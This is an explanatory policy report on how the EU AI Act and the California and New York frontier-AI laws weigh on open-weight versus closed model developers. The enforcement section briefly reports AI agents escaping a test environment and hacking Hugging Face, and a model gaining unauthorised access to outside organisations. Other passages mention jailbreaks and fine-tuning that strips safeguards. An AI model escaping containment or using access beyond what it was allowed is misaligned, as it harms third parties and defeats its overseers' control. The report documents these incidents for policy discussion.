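# Regulation and Investment for Open-Weight and Closed AI Models

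## Open-weight and closed models, and how to compare their burdens

Once trained, an AI model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude is largely a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training uses a great deal of computing power to adjust the weights until the model responds usefully to what people type. Anyone who has the weights, the model's architecture and some software can run the model without training it again. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access over the internet. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China, and Mistral in France, publish weights for anyone to download. Governments have begun to write rules that affect both groups, and people disagree about which group the rules favour.

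### Degrees of openness

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, calls a model open if anyone can download its weights, run them on their own machines and adapt them, and closed if the developer controls access. A closed model may be kept within the company or offered to the public through a website or an API (an interface through which other firms' software sends requests to the model).

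"Open-weight" is a more exact label than "open-source", which implies more than access to a model's weights. Software must meet ten criteria to count as open source, and CSET cites Meta's Llama 2 as a downloadable model whose licence departed from them. People also disagree about whether an open-source AI model's training data and code must be public. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) reserves "open-source" for models whose developers disclose both. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that nobody can rebuild a model from its weights alone, so many releases called "open" are less transparent than they sound. European law has its own test for open source, and an exemption depends on it.

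Models can also fall between fully closed and fully open. The AI policy researcher Irene Solaiman set out six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, cloud or API access, downloadable, and fully open. *Unbundling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, cites this scale but argues that even it is too simple. A developer can open or withhold the data, the model itself, the source code, the documentation, the metadata and the infrastructure separately, and the paper would have policymakers look at each. That is a fair point about transparency. But the step from API access to download matters far more for regulatory burden than the other steps on Solaiman's scale, because the developer then loses control of the model.

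Fine-tuning and distillation complicate the comparison between open-weight and closed models. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model, and it needs far less computing than the original training. The developer of a closed model can forbid fine-tuning or offer it as a supervised service, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune it in private. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. It does not require access to the weights, so keeping them secret only partly protects a closed model. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter of July 2026, describes distillation as a widely used way to improve and evaluate models, and distinguishes it from unlawfully extracting value from closed models. In a position statement the same month, Anthropic argued that distillation on an industrial scale can bring Chinese developers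 to within a few months of the American frontier, despite their shortage of chips.

### What a developer can do while it holds the weights

A closed developer can update its safety filters, cut off a customer, watch for patterns of misuse or shut the whole system down, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) sets out. Events in June 2026 showed most of these powers in use. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the company could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. McCann (2026) reported in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* that they returned after 19 days, with new safeguards and changed terms of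 access. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company keeps customer data for 30 days to detect and study jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards), a policy it admits has "real costs" with customers.

None of this works on a copy that someone has already downloaded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes open-weight releases as irreversible and their safeguards as easier to remove. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that removal sometimes takes minutes. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it. Even the industry letter defending open weights concedes that released weights are beyond the original developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace.

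After releasing a model's weights, the developer controls its use mainly through a licence. Many licences forbid particular uses, but according to *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), open developers have few ways to detect violations when the model runs on someone else's machine, and many would face substantial legal barriers to enforcing the terms. The study still predicts that private companies will comply, because breaking a licence carries legal risk. Other users may ignore the terms. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but its models were allegedly used in Chinese military work.

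Some control remains after a model's weights are published. A company that publishes weights may also sell hosted access to the same model, and it can monitor and block use on that service. MacCarthy adds that most people get open models through a few intermediaries, such as the model repository Hugging Face or the large cloud companies, and that a US ban could reach them. Part of the control therefore passes from the developer to other firms, but most AI rules proposed so far put their duties on the developer.

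### One rule, two costs

Regulatory burden here means the expense, delay, liability and forgone releases that a rule imposes on a developer. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) argues that open developers would struggle to comply with any policy that holds them responsible for what other people do with their models, and might find it impossible. This is the main reason to think that a law that looks neutral between open and closed models may not be. How far the argument holds depends on what the law requires. Suppose a law has three articles, none of which mentions openness. They require developers to test a model before release, report serious incidents, and be able to shut the model down.

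Open-weight and closed developers have the most similar burdens during testing before release, when both still hold the weights. Testing a closed model can still take considerable work. Anthropic reports that its own teams, two governments and several outside organisations spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Testing is harder for an open-weight developer because someone may remove the model's safeguards within a week of release, so the developer needs to know what the model can do without them. OpenAI examined tamper resistance before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. The larger model scored within 1.2 percentage points of the company's frontier closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

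A closed developer can also patch a flaw discovered a month after launch, while an open developer has to find it before release, and may have to delay or abandon the release as a result. How heavy this burden is depends heavily on the standard a release must meet. The *International AI Safety Report* discusses judging open releases by marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Under that standard, a developer that only matches a model already in circulation should pass fairly easily, and the first to publish a new level of capability would carry most of the burden.

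Whether incident reporting weighs more on open-weight or closed developers depends on what the duty requires. If someone breaks into a hospital's network using a closed developer's service, the developer may have logs of it. If the attacker runs downloaded weights on a rented server, the developer may learn of the attack from the news, or never. So a duty to report known incidents adds very little work for open-weight developers, and most of the paperwork falls on closed developers, who see more. A duty to look for incidents puts the heavier burden on open-weight developers. Mandatory monitoring of downstream use, or liability for a model's outputs, would substantially raise the legal risk of open development, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023). The EU's drafters seem to have noticed the problem. As Özcan and colleagues describe it, the EU's voluntary code of practice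 accepts that open models are hard to monitor after release and steers their developers towards safeguards and documentation beforehand.

Shutdown requirements create the widest gap between the two burdens, and the wording of the law again determines which developer bears the heavier one. If the law covers every copy, no open-weight developer can comply, and the requirement amounts to a ban on publishing weights. If it covers only copies under the developer's control, an open-weight developer can comply by closing its own hosted service and taking down the download page, even though thousands of copies keep running. A closed developer can comply with either version, so it can also be made to comply with an order it thinks is mistaken. Anthropic called the June directive a misunderstanding but still had to withdraw a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

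Some duties probably favour open developers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites a 2024 index in which open-weight developers were on average more transparent than closed ones, especially about how they built their models. A rule requiring such documentation would therefore require less new work from them.

### Duties, costs, scrutiny and exemptions

People who say that a government is "tougher" on one type of model often conflate four things: legal duties, the cost of complying with them, scrutiny, and exemptions. The cost can differ even when the wording of the duty is identical, as described above. Scrutiny means official testing, inquiries and threats, whether or not a binding rule backs them. An exemption means that a rule exists but doesn't apply to a particular developer.

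The White House's 2026 review of advanced models shows why they need separating. The review is voluntary, so it formally imposes no duty. MacCarthy calls it "voluntary in name only" because a company that refuses risks export controls or some other intervention, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) describes a de facto licensing system whose terms the administration had still not published in October. Closed developers therefore face a burden that a survey of statutes would miss. Open models are exempt, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett reported in August in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026). Yet Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) argues that secrecy itself helps the large companies that have read the framework, a group that mostly excluded open-source developers.

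Open developers can face the same kind of informal scrutiny. In July 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that officials would look into Chinese models, which should meet the same standards as American ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) pointed out that there were no detailed American safety standards at the time. His statement gave developers no new obligations, but a company choosing a model to build on might reasonably have hesitated to pick a Chinese one.

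An exemption reduces a developer's burden only by as much as the duty it removes would have added. The EU's AI Act exempts open models from some transparency obligations unless they pose "systemic risk", so the developers of the most capable open models benefit least from the exemption.

### Two claims about who benefits

Some argue that regulation favours closed developers. Brookings warns that rules which penalise open-weight systems would privilege closed ones and hand leadership in open models to other countries. As described above, duties that presuppose control over a model are easier to meet for developers who have it. Some critics also suggest a motive. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among those who say that scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from smaller rivals that cannot meet them.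 Anthropic denies wanting this. In its July statement, the company opposes a ban on open weights and calls for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with less capable ones exempt. Even if the denial is sincere, a uniform testing duty could still favour closed developers, because the costs of complying may differ between open and closed models.

The rival claim is that regulation favours open developers because it covers them less. Legislators write exemptions for open models because they value them, and officials can more easily stop a closed model because somebody is able to switch it off. MacCarthy gives the example of Meta, which released Muse Spark 1.1 as a closed model and plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. He thinks it makes no sense to exempt version 1.2 from testing that version 1.1 would have to undergo, when both might misbehave in the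 same way. He answers the objection that testing is pointless if users can strip out the safeguards by arguing that closed models can also lose theirs, through fine-tuning or distillation. This is only partly convincing, since a closed developer can at least supervise fine-tuning on its own service.

The underlying disagreement is about what equal treatment means. If it means the same duties, every exemption for open models is a favour, but if it means the same cost, some exemptions only offset a disadvantage, and the question is whether they offset too much. Companies also don't divide neatly into supporters and critics of open models. OpenAI warned Washington about the risks of powerful open-weight models in July, according to Axios, but it also signed the industry letter defending them.

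### Why comparing companies misleads

Comparing how much open and closed developers spend on compliance, or how much capital they raise, is difficult because the two groups differ in several other ways. Brookings notes that venture investment and valuations in the open-weight field are far smaller than those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Openness also correlates with nationality. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* describes Chinese labs as the global default for open weights, while the leading American labs keep even their older models closed. Closed models also tend to be more capable. The *International AI Safety Report* put the capability lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one, at less than a year.

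Each of these can be mistaken for an effect of openness. Many laws apply only above a threshold of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Such a law may cover more closed developers simply because they train larger models. A restriction on Chinese models will mostly affect open ones, even if the officials behind it care only about China. A fixed compliance cost, such as a team of lawyers, is a greater burden for a start-up than for a large company, whether or not they release their weights. Comparisons of investment have the same problem. An investor who prefers Anthropic to a small open-weight company may be attracted by Anthropic's revenue or its lead over competitors, and open-weight developers also earn revenue differently.

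Better evidence comes from cases where fewer things differ besides the type of release. One can compare what a rule would require of the same company under each type, or follow a company that has switched from one to the other. Meta's two versions of Muse Spark come close to this because they share an owner, a home government and presumably much of their technology. But the later version is likely to be more capable, and officials may treat it differently for that reason alone.

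## The European Union's AI Act and its open-source exemption

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, contains an exemption for open-source models. Chapter V of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and fit into many products. Its duties fall on the "provider", normally the company that develops a model and puts it on the European market. Selling API access to a model and uploading its weights to a public repository both count as putting it on the market. OpenAI and DeepSeek are therefore both providers, though neither is European, and the exemption determines how much their duties can differ.

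### What an open-source provider escapes

The European Commission's *Article 53* page, in its current text, lists four main duties for providers. They must keep technical documentation of how they trained and tested the model and give it to the authorities on request. They must give a second set of documents to companies that build products on the model. They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including rights holders' opt-outs from data mining. They must also publish a summary of the content they used for training. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

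Article 55 applies only to models with "systemic risk", a category for the most advanced models, whose effects could spread across the European market. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists four further duties for providers of these models, shown in the last four rows below.

| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Either kind, with systemic risk |
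|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documents for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU (foreign providers) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
| Assessing and reducing systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
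| Tracking and reporting serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity protection | No | No | Yes |

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two reasons for the exemption. Open-source models contribute to research and economic growth, and a provider that publishes its weights and architecture has already been transparent about the model. Two of the duties remain because a model's weights reveal little about which books or websites the developer used for training or whether it respected copyright.

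The exemption is worth less than it may sound. Companies with models below the systemic-risk threshold don't have to do the Article 55 work, which would probably cost the most, whether their models are closed or open-source. The exemption saves an open-source company from preparing two sets of documents and, if it is based outside the EU, from appointing a representative. But to qualify, the company has to publish the model's architecture, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means of building it into other software, so it will have written part of the second set anyway.

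The exemption ends once a model has systemic risk. The Commission says only that an open licence is then "not sufficient" to excuse the provider, but the reason follows from its argument about transparency. Publishing weights lets other people inspect a model but doesn't make it less able to help someone plan an attack, which justifies the Article 55 duties. The reason for restoring the documentation duties is less obvious, since a powerful open model is as easy to inspect as a weak one. The best answer is probably that regulators can't tell from the weights how a company tested its model, and they have more reason to ask when the model is dangerous.

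### Licences and monetisation

A company can publish its weights and still fail the Act's test for open source. Under the guidelines, the licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. A licence fails if it bars commercial use or redistribution, or if it requires a separate licence above a certain number of users. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 sets such a limit at 700 million monthly users, so even the smaller Llama 3.1 models probably don't qualify. A licence may still forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restriction is proportionate and doesn't unfairly target particular groups.

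Providers also lose the exemption if they make money from access to the model, a condition the Commission interprets broadly. It includes charging commercial users while letting academics use the model for free, and advertising on the only website that hosts the model. Collecting users' personal data counts too, unless the provider needs it strictly for security. Optional paid services do not count, even premium versions with extra features. A developer can therefore publish a model's weights and sell hosted access to the same model, provided people can still download it freely.

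The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so a provider that disregards them is taking a risk.

Open-weight developers also have an unusually easy way to avoid the Act's obligations. If a developer clearly excludes the EU from its licence, and another company builds the model into a product for sale there, that company becomes the provider. A closed developer would have to turn away European customers to leave the EU market, whereas an open-weight developer needs only a sentence in its licence, and Europeans may well use the model anyway.

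### Training compute and the two thresholds

The Commission relies on training compute to decide which models the rules cover. It generally treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 operations and the model can generate language, or images or video from text. Companies use roughly that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that include the weights). Academic groups and non-profits often use less to train research models, so many of those models don't need the exemption.

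Above 10^25 operations, a hundred times more, the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk. (Laws in California and New York also use compute thresholds.) The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass this line, which may be before training starts. For a standard language model, it can estimate the total with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training run. The six is there because processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Two well-known open-weight models, with the figures their developers published, come out as follows:

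- Llama 3.1 405B: 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25
- DeepSeek-V3: 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, more than Llama, but its "mixture of experts" design uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. Putting all 671 billion into the formula would give 6.0 × 10^25, well above the threshold, but this would overstate the computation. The Commission offers the short formula for "dense" models, which use all their parameters every time, and its general method counts the operations that training actually performs. Using 37 billion puts DeepSeek-V3 at about a third of the threshold, while Llama is at nearly four times the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%, so modest errors in the published figures wouldn't move either model across the line. Fine-tuning and the generation of private training data also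 count towards the total, but they would have to triple DeepSeek-V3's figure for it to reach the threshold.

In DeepSeek's own tests, DeepSeek-V3 roughly matched Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge and did much better in mathematics, with less than a tenth of the training compute. The threshold therefore puts the heavier duties on Llama because it took more compute to train, even though DeepSeek-V3 is at least as capable.

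The counting rules make this problem worse for distilled models. The developer must count the computing it used to privately generate the other model's outputs, including outputs it discarded, but not the far larger amount used to train that model. An open-weight developer that distils a closed frontier model can therefore gain a lot of capability while adding little to its official computing total.

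Under the Act, a model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Using more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train a model only creates a presumption that it meets this test. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk. A provider above it can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it bears the burden of proof and can't cite its safeguards as a reason. Because "most advanced" changes over time, Meta would have a strong argument that a model from 2024 no longer belongs in the category. Neither company faces an immediate deadline, since providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

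A compute threshold favours developers that train efficiently. Many of them publish weights, but a closed company with an equally efficient model would also avoid the Article 55 duties.

### Who answers for a modified model

Anyone can modify an open-weight model, so there have to be rules on who is responsible for the result. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. A third would be about 1.1 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-V3 and 1.3 × 10^25 for Llama 3.1 405B. A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of the relevant compute threshold instead. The new provider's documentation and copyright duties cover only the modification. If the original model had systemic risk, the new provider also takes on the Article 55 duties.

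The Commission acknowledges that few modifications today meet this threshold. Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below it, as does removing a model's safeguards. Someone who removes the safeguards from an open-weight model will therefore usually have no duties under Chapter V.

That leaves the original developer. The Commission justifies its threshold by arguing that a provider cannot reasonably foresee how very large modifications will change the risk. This seems to imply that providers should foresee the effects of smaller ones. For an open-weight developer, these include any change a stranger might make on a modest budget.

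Closed developers can supervise the fine-tuning they sell through an API, but they may also bear more responsibility. The Commission suggests that control of the weights may determine who counts as the modifier, which could make a closed developer responsible for a customer's fine-tuning.

### Safety measures that depend on holding the weights

Providers can show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55 by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which independent experts drafted. Its safety chapter describes what a provider of a systemic-risk model should do in practice.

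Some of the safety measures the chapter suggests work only while the developer holds the weights, such as filtering inputs and outputs or limiting API access to vetted users. Removing dangerous material from the training data still helps after publication, and training a model to refuse harmful requests helps until somebody fine-tunes the refusals away. These measures are examples. The chapter requires safeguards to be robust enough against attack, including by fine-tuning, given how the company plans to release the model. That standard is harder to meet once the weights are public.

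Signatories also agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and to restrict, withdraw or recall it when necessary. An open-weight developer cannot recall downloaded copies, so its control over those risks depends almost entirely on its decision whether to publish.

The rules on monitoring are more accommodating. A signatory can log how people use its hosted service, but it can also search public forums, software repositories and known malware for signs of misuse. Once it learns that its model was involved in a serious incident, it has two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five to report a serious cybersecurity breach and ten to report a death. Signatories have to check sources such as police and media reports, but they need to report only what they know.

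Two other provisions help open-weight developers directly. Signatories must normally give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, and publishing the weights can meet this requirement. The duty to protect a model against theft also ends when the developer publishes its weights. It doesn't apply to models less capable than one people can already download, so a strong open-weight release can relieve closed developers with weaker models of a potentially expensive obligation.

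*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, listed 21 signatories in September 2026. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, along with Mistral and IBM, which publish weights. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Euronews (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign, claiming that the Code restricts innovation. No Chinese company was on the first list, according to TechInformed, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were still absent a year later.

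Companies that don't sign the Code have the same legal duties and must explain how they meet them by other means. The Commission warns that these companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. It may also reduce a signatory's fine in light of its commitments. Several of the best-known open-weight developers have not signed, so they may attract more scrutiny for that reason rather than for publishing weights.

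### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now inspect models, restrict access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, describes the supervision before August as very cooperative. The requests went to more than 30 recipients, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险*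 (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网. The Commission did not publish the full list, so outsiders can't tell how many recipients were open-weight developers.

Public attention has centred on two closed developers because of what their models did over the summer. OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office questioned both companies after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman had already warned in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Neither the questions nor the warning is a finding that anyone broke the law.

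Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The article on 虎嗅网 argues that this may exclude unreleased models in internal testing. The guidelines suggest wider coverage, since the Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its main training run and expects providers to manage systemic risks from then on. Under the narrower reading, Article 55 would not cover a company's experiments with an unreleased model, whether or not the company later published the weights.

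The Commission also has limited capacity. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and by October it was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of its work (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). A team of that size can't examine every provider closely, and the obvious companies to start with are those with large European businesses and recent incidents, which at the moment are mostly closed developers.

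Legislators amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and banned systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child abuse material (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The consolidated text of Article 53 shows no amendments, so the exemption from the documentation duties is unchanged.

None of the material above includes an estimate of compliance costs. The European Commission says that signing the Code reduces a company's administrative burden, but does not say by how much for either open or closed developers.

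### Does the exemption encourage openness?

To bring the research and growth the Commission hopes for, the exemption should persuade some companies to open models they would otherwise keep closed. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer et al., 2025) uses game theory to work out when such a rule would succeed.

Their game has two players. A "generalist" has built a general-purpose model with performance a. A "specialist" can fine-tune it for a particular field, raising its performance to b, and the two share revenue equal to b. Before they start, a regulator sets an openness threshold t, between 0 and 1, and a penalty p. The generalist pays the penalty if its model is less open than t. In the EU's case, the penalty would be the cost of the duties that open-source models are exempt from.

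The players first bargain over d, the generalist's share of the revenue from a closed model. The generalist then chooses how open to make the model, w, where 0 means closed and 1 means fully open. Finally, the specialist decides how much to improve it. Their payoffs are:

- Generalist: [e × w + d × (1 − w)] × b − a × w − c × b × (1 − w) − p, with p charged only if w is below t
- Specialist: [1 − d × (1 − w)] × b − (b − a)² / w − c × b × w

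Here e is the reputational reward for openness and c is the cost of running the model. As the generalist opens the model, it gives up revenue and takes on the work of documenting and releasing it, but it gains reputation and saves on hosting. The specialist can improve an open model more cheaply but has to pay to run it.

Qiu and colleagues solve the game backwards, starting with the specialist, who does best by choosing

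b = a + w × [1 − d × (1 − w) − c × w] / 2

If d is 0.5 and c is 0.01, raising openness from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the specialist's improvement from about 0.03 to 0.19. The generalist anticipates this. It compares staying closed and paying the penalty with opening the model just enough to reach the threshold, and it opens only if

p > t × [a + (d − e − c) × b]

The right-hand side is what the generalist loses by opening the model. This loss grows with the threshold and usually with the model's performance, so it takes a larger penalty to persuade the developer of a strong model to open it.

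Without regulation, generalists tend to keep strong models closed, and may partly open weak ones so that specialists will improve them. If the regulator sets a high openness threshold and a modest penalty, the generalist keeps its model closed and pays the penalty, which leaves both players worse off. If the threshold and the penalty are both very high, the generalist withdraws from the market. With a better-chosen combination, it opens the model exactly as far as the threshold. Both players can gain from this when the model is weak, because the specialist's improvements increase the revenue they share, but when the model is strong, the specialist gains at the generalist's expense.

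These results depend on cost functions and parameter values that the researchers chose. They point out that real developers also tend to keep their strongest models closed, but many other theories would predict the same. The game reduces openness to a single number, and it leaves out safety risks and competition between developers, as the paper acknowledges. It also assumes that the developer of a fully open model earns only reputation. Under the EU guidelines, the developer could still sell hosted access, so opening a model may cost less than the game implies.

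Even so, the inequality helps to explain why the EU's exemption probably has little influence on the leading closed developers. Having to prepare two sets of documents and appoint a representative is a small penalty compared with the revenue that OpenAI or Anthropic would risk by publishing its best model's weights. The Act also differs from the game in how it treats models with systemic risk. In the game, any sufficiently open model escapes the penalty, but under the Act a model with systemic risk is subject to the full set of duties however open it is. Publishing such a model would not reduce the developer's duties under Articles 53 to 55, and the developer would then have to meet the Article 55 duties without control of the weights.

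## State laws in California and New York

In September 2025, California passed the first American law on the safety of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose models. New York's governor signed a similar law three months later. Unlike the EU's AI Act, neither law exempts open-source models. But both leave out the requirements of SB 1047, an earlier California bill, that would have been hardest for an open-weight developer to meet.

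### SB 1047 and copies outside the developer's control

The California legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, but the governor vetoed it, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as a biological weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack doing $500 million of damage to infrastructure.

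The bill's shutdown duty alone would not have banned open weights. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. The bill defined this as stopping the training, the model, and any derivatives, including exact copies, that the developer controlled. Because the duty did not extend to copies outside the developer's control, a company that had published its weights could have complied by switching off its own servers. Operators of very large computing clusters would also have had to be able to cut off customers, but only those using enough computing to train a covered model. This would not have included someone running a downloaded copy on a few rented servers.

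Other duties had no such limit. A developer had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor any derivative posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it could not release a model if that risk remained. Its testing plan had to cover later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. A closed developer could have met these duties partly by supervising its customers. These duties would have been the bill's heaviest burden on open-weight developers, who would have had to judge, before release, what anyone might do with the weights.

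A company that fine-tuned a covered model would have become responsible for the new version only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. That compute threshold is almost four-fifths of the estimated 3.8 × 10^25 operations Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B from scratch. For a model at SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations, the EU's one-third rule gives a similar figure of about 3.3 × 10^25.

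The bill was less clear about small modifications. Read literally, it counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, and removing a model's safeguards costs far less. The blogger Zvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, counted every fine-tuned version below the computing threshold as a derivative, which is probably what the legislators intended. Under either reading, the original developer's testing plan had to consider such modifications.

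Under the bill, if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30% for later violations. If that compute cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and then $30 million. The state could also have sought damages, which the bill did not cap. The bill voided any contract term that shifted this liability to users in exchange for access, so an open-weight developer could not have used its licence to make downloaders liable.

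### SB 53 and the RAISE Act as enacted

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 53* contains the final text. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The table compares the vetoed bill with SB 53 and with the amended RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate (2026).

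| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Developers with the full set of duties | All developers of covered models | Those with annual revenue above $500 million | Those with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Ban on releases that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
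| Ability to shut the model down | Yes, for copies the developer controls | No | No |
| Yearly independent audit | Yes | No | No |
| Time limit for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
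| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Both enacted laws concern "catastrophic risk", roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. Every developer of a frontier model must publish a short report when it releases the model, listing the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. The developer must also report critical safety incidents and must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

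Large developers must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they test for catastrophic risk, reduce it and decide whether to release a model. They must summarise their risk assessments in each release report and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. New York also requires them to file a statement of who owns them and pay a share of their supervising office's costs.

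The fines in the table apply only to large developers. A start-up with less than $500 million in revenue that trains a frontier model has reporting duties, but the state cannot fine it for neglecting them. Even for the smallest large developer, California's maximum fine per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue, whereas the EU's maximum is at least 3%.

The RAISE Act was originally much closer to SB 1047. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the version first signed required yearly independent audits and covered models that a company had spent at least $5 million distilling from a frontier model. That version also barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*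 notes that the amendment lowered the maximum fines, which had been $10 million and $30 million. The final text drops the distillation rule, so an open-weight developer can distill a closed frontier model and stay outside the law if its own training stays below the threshold.

The threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times the one at which the EU presumes systemic risk. On the earlier estimates, Llama 3.1 405B reaches 38% of it and DeepSeek-V3 about 3%. A developer using DeepSeek-V3's design would have to train on about 450 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, 30 times as many as DeepSeek used. Both states also count the developer's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) toward the total, so newer models may be closer. Neither law covers Llama 3.1 405B or DeepSeek-V3, because both are below the threshold, and their openness makes no difference.

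### Compliance after the weights are public

Uploading weights counts as deploying a model under both laws, since both define deployment to include making a model available for copying or modification. An open-weight developer must therefore publish the same report as the developer of a closed model, and can complete all of it without controlling the model after release.

An open-weight developer could find the framework harder to write, because it has to explain how the company responds to incidents. But each company chooses its own measures, so a developer that publishes weights can leave out a promise to cut off dangerous users. A company that makes this promise risks a fine for breaking it. The framework must also cover the security of model weights, but only "unreleased" ones, so the duty ends for a model once its weights are published.

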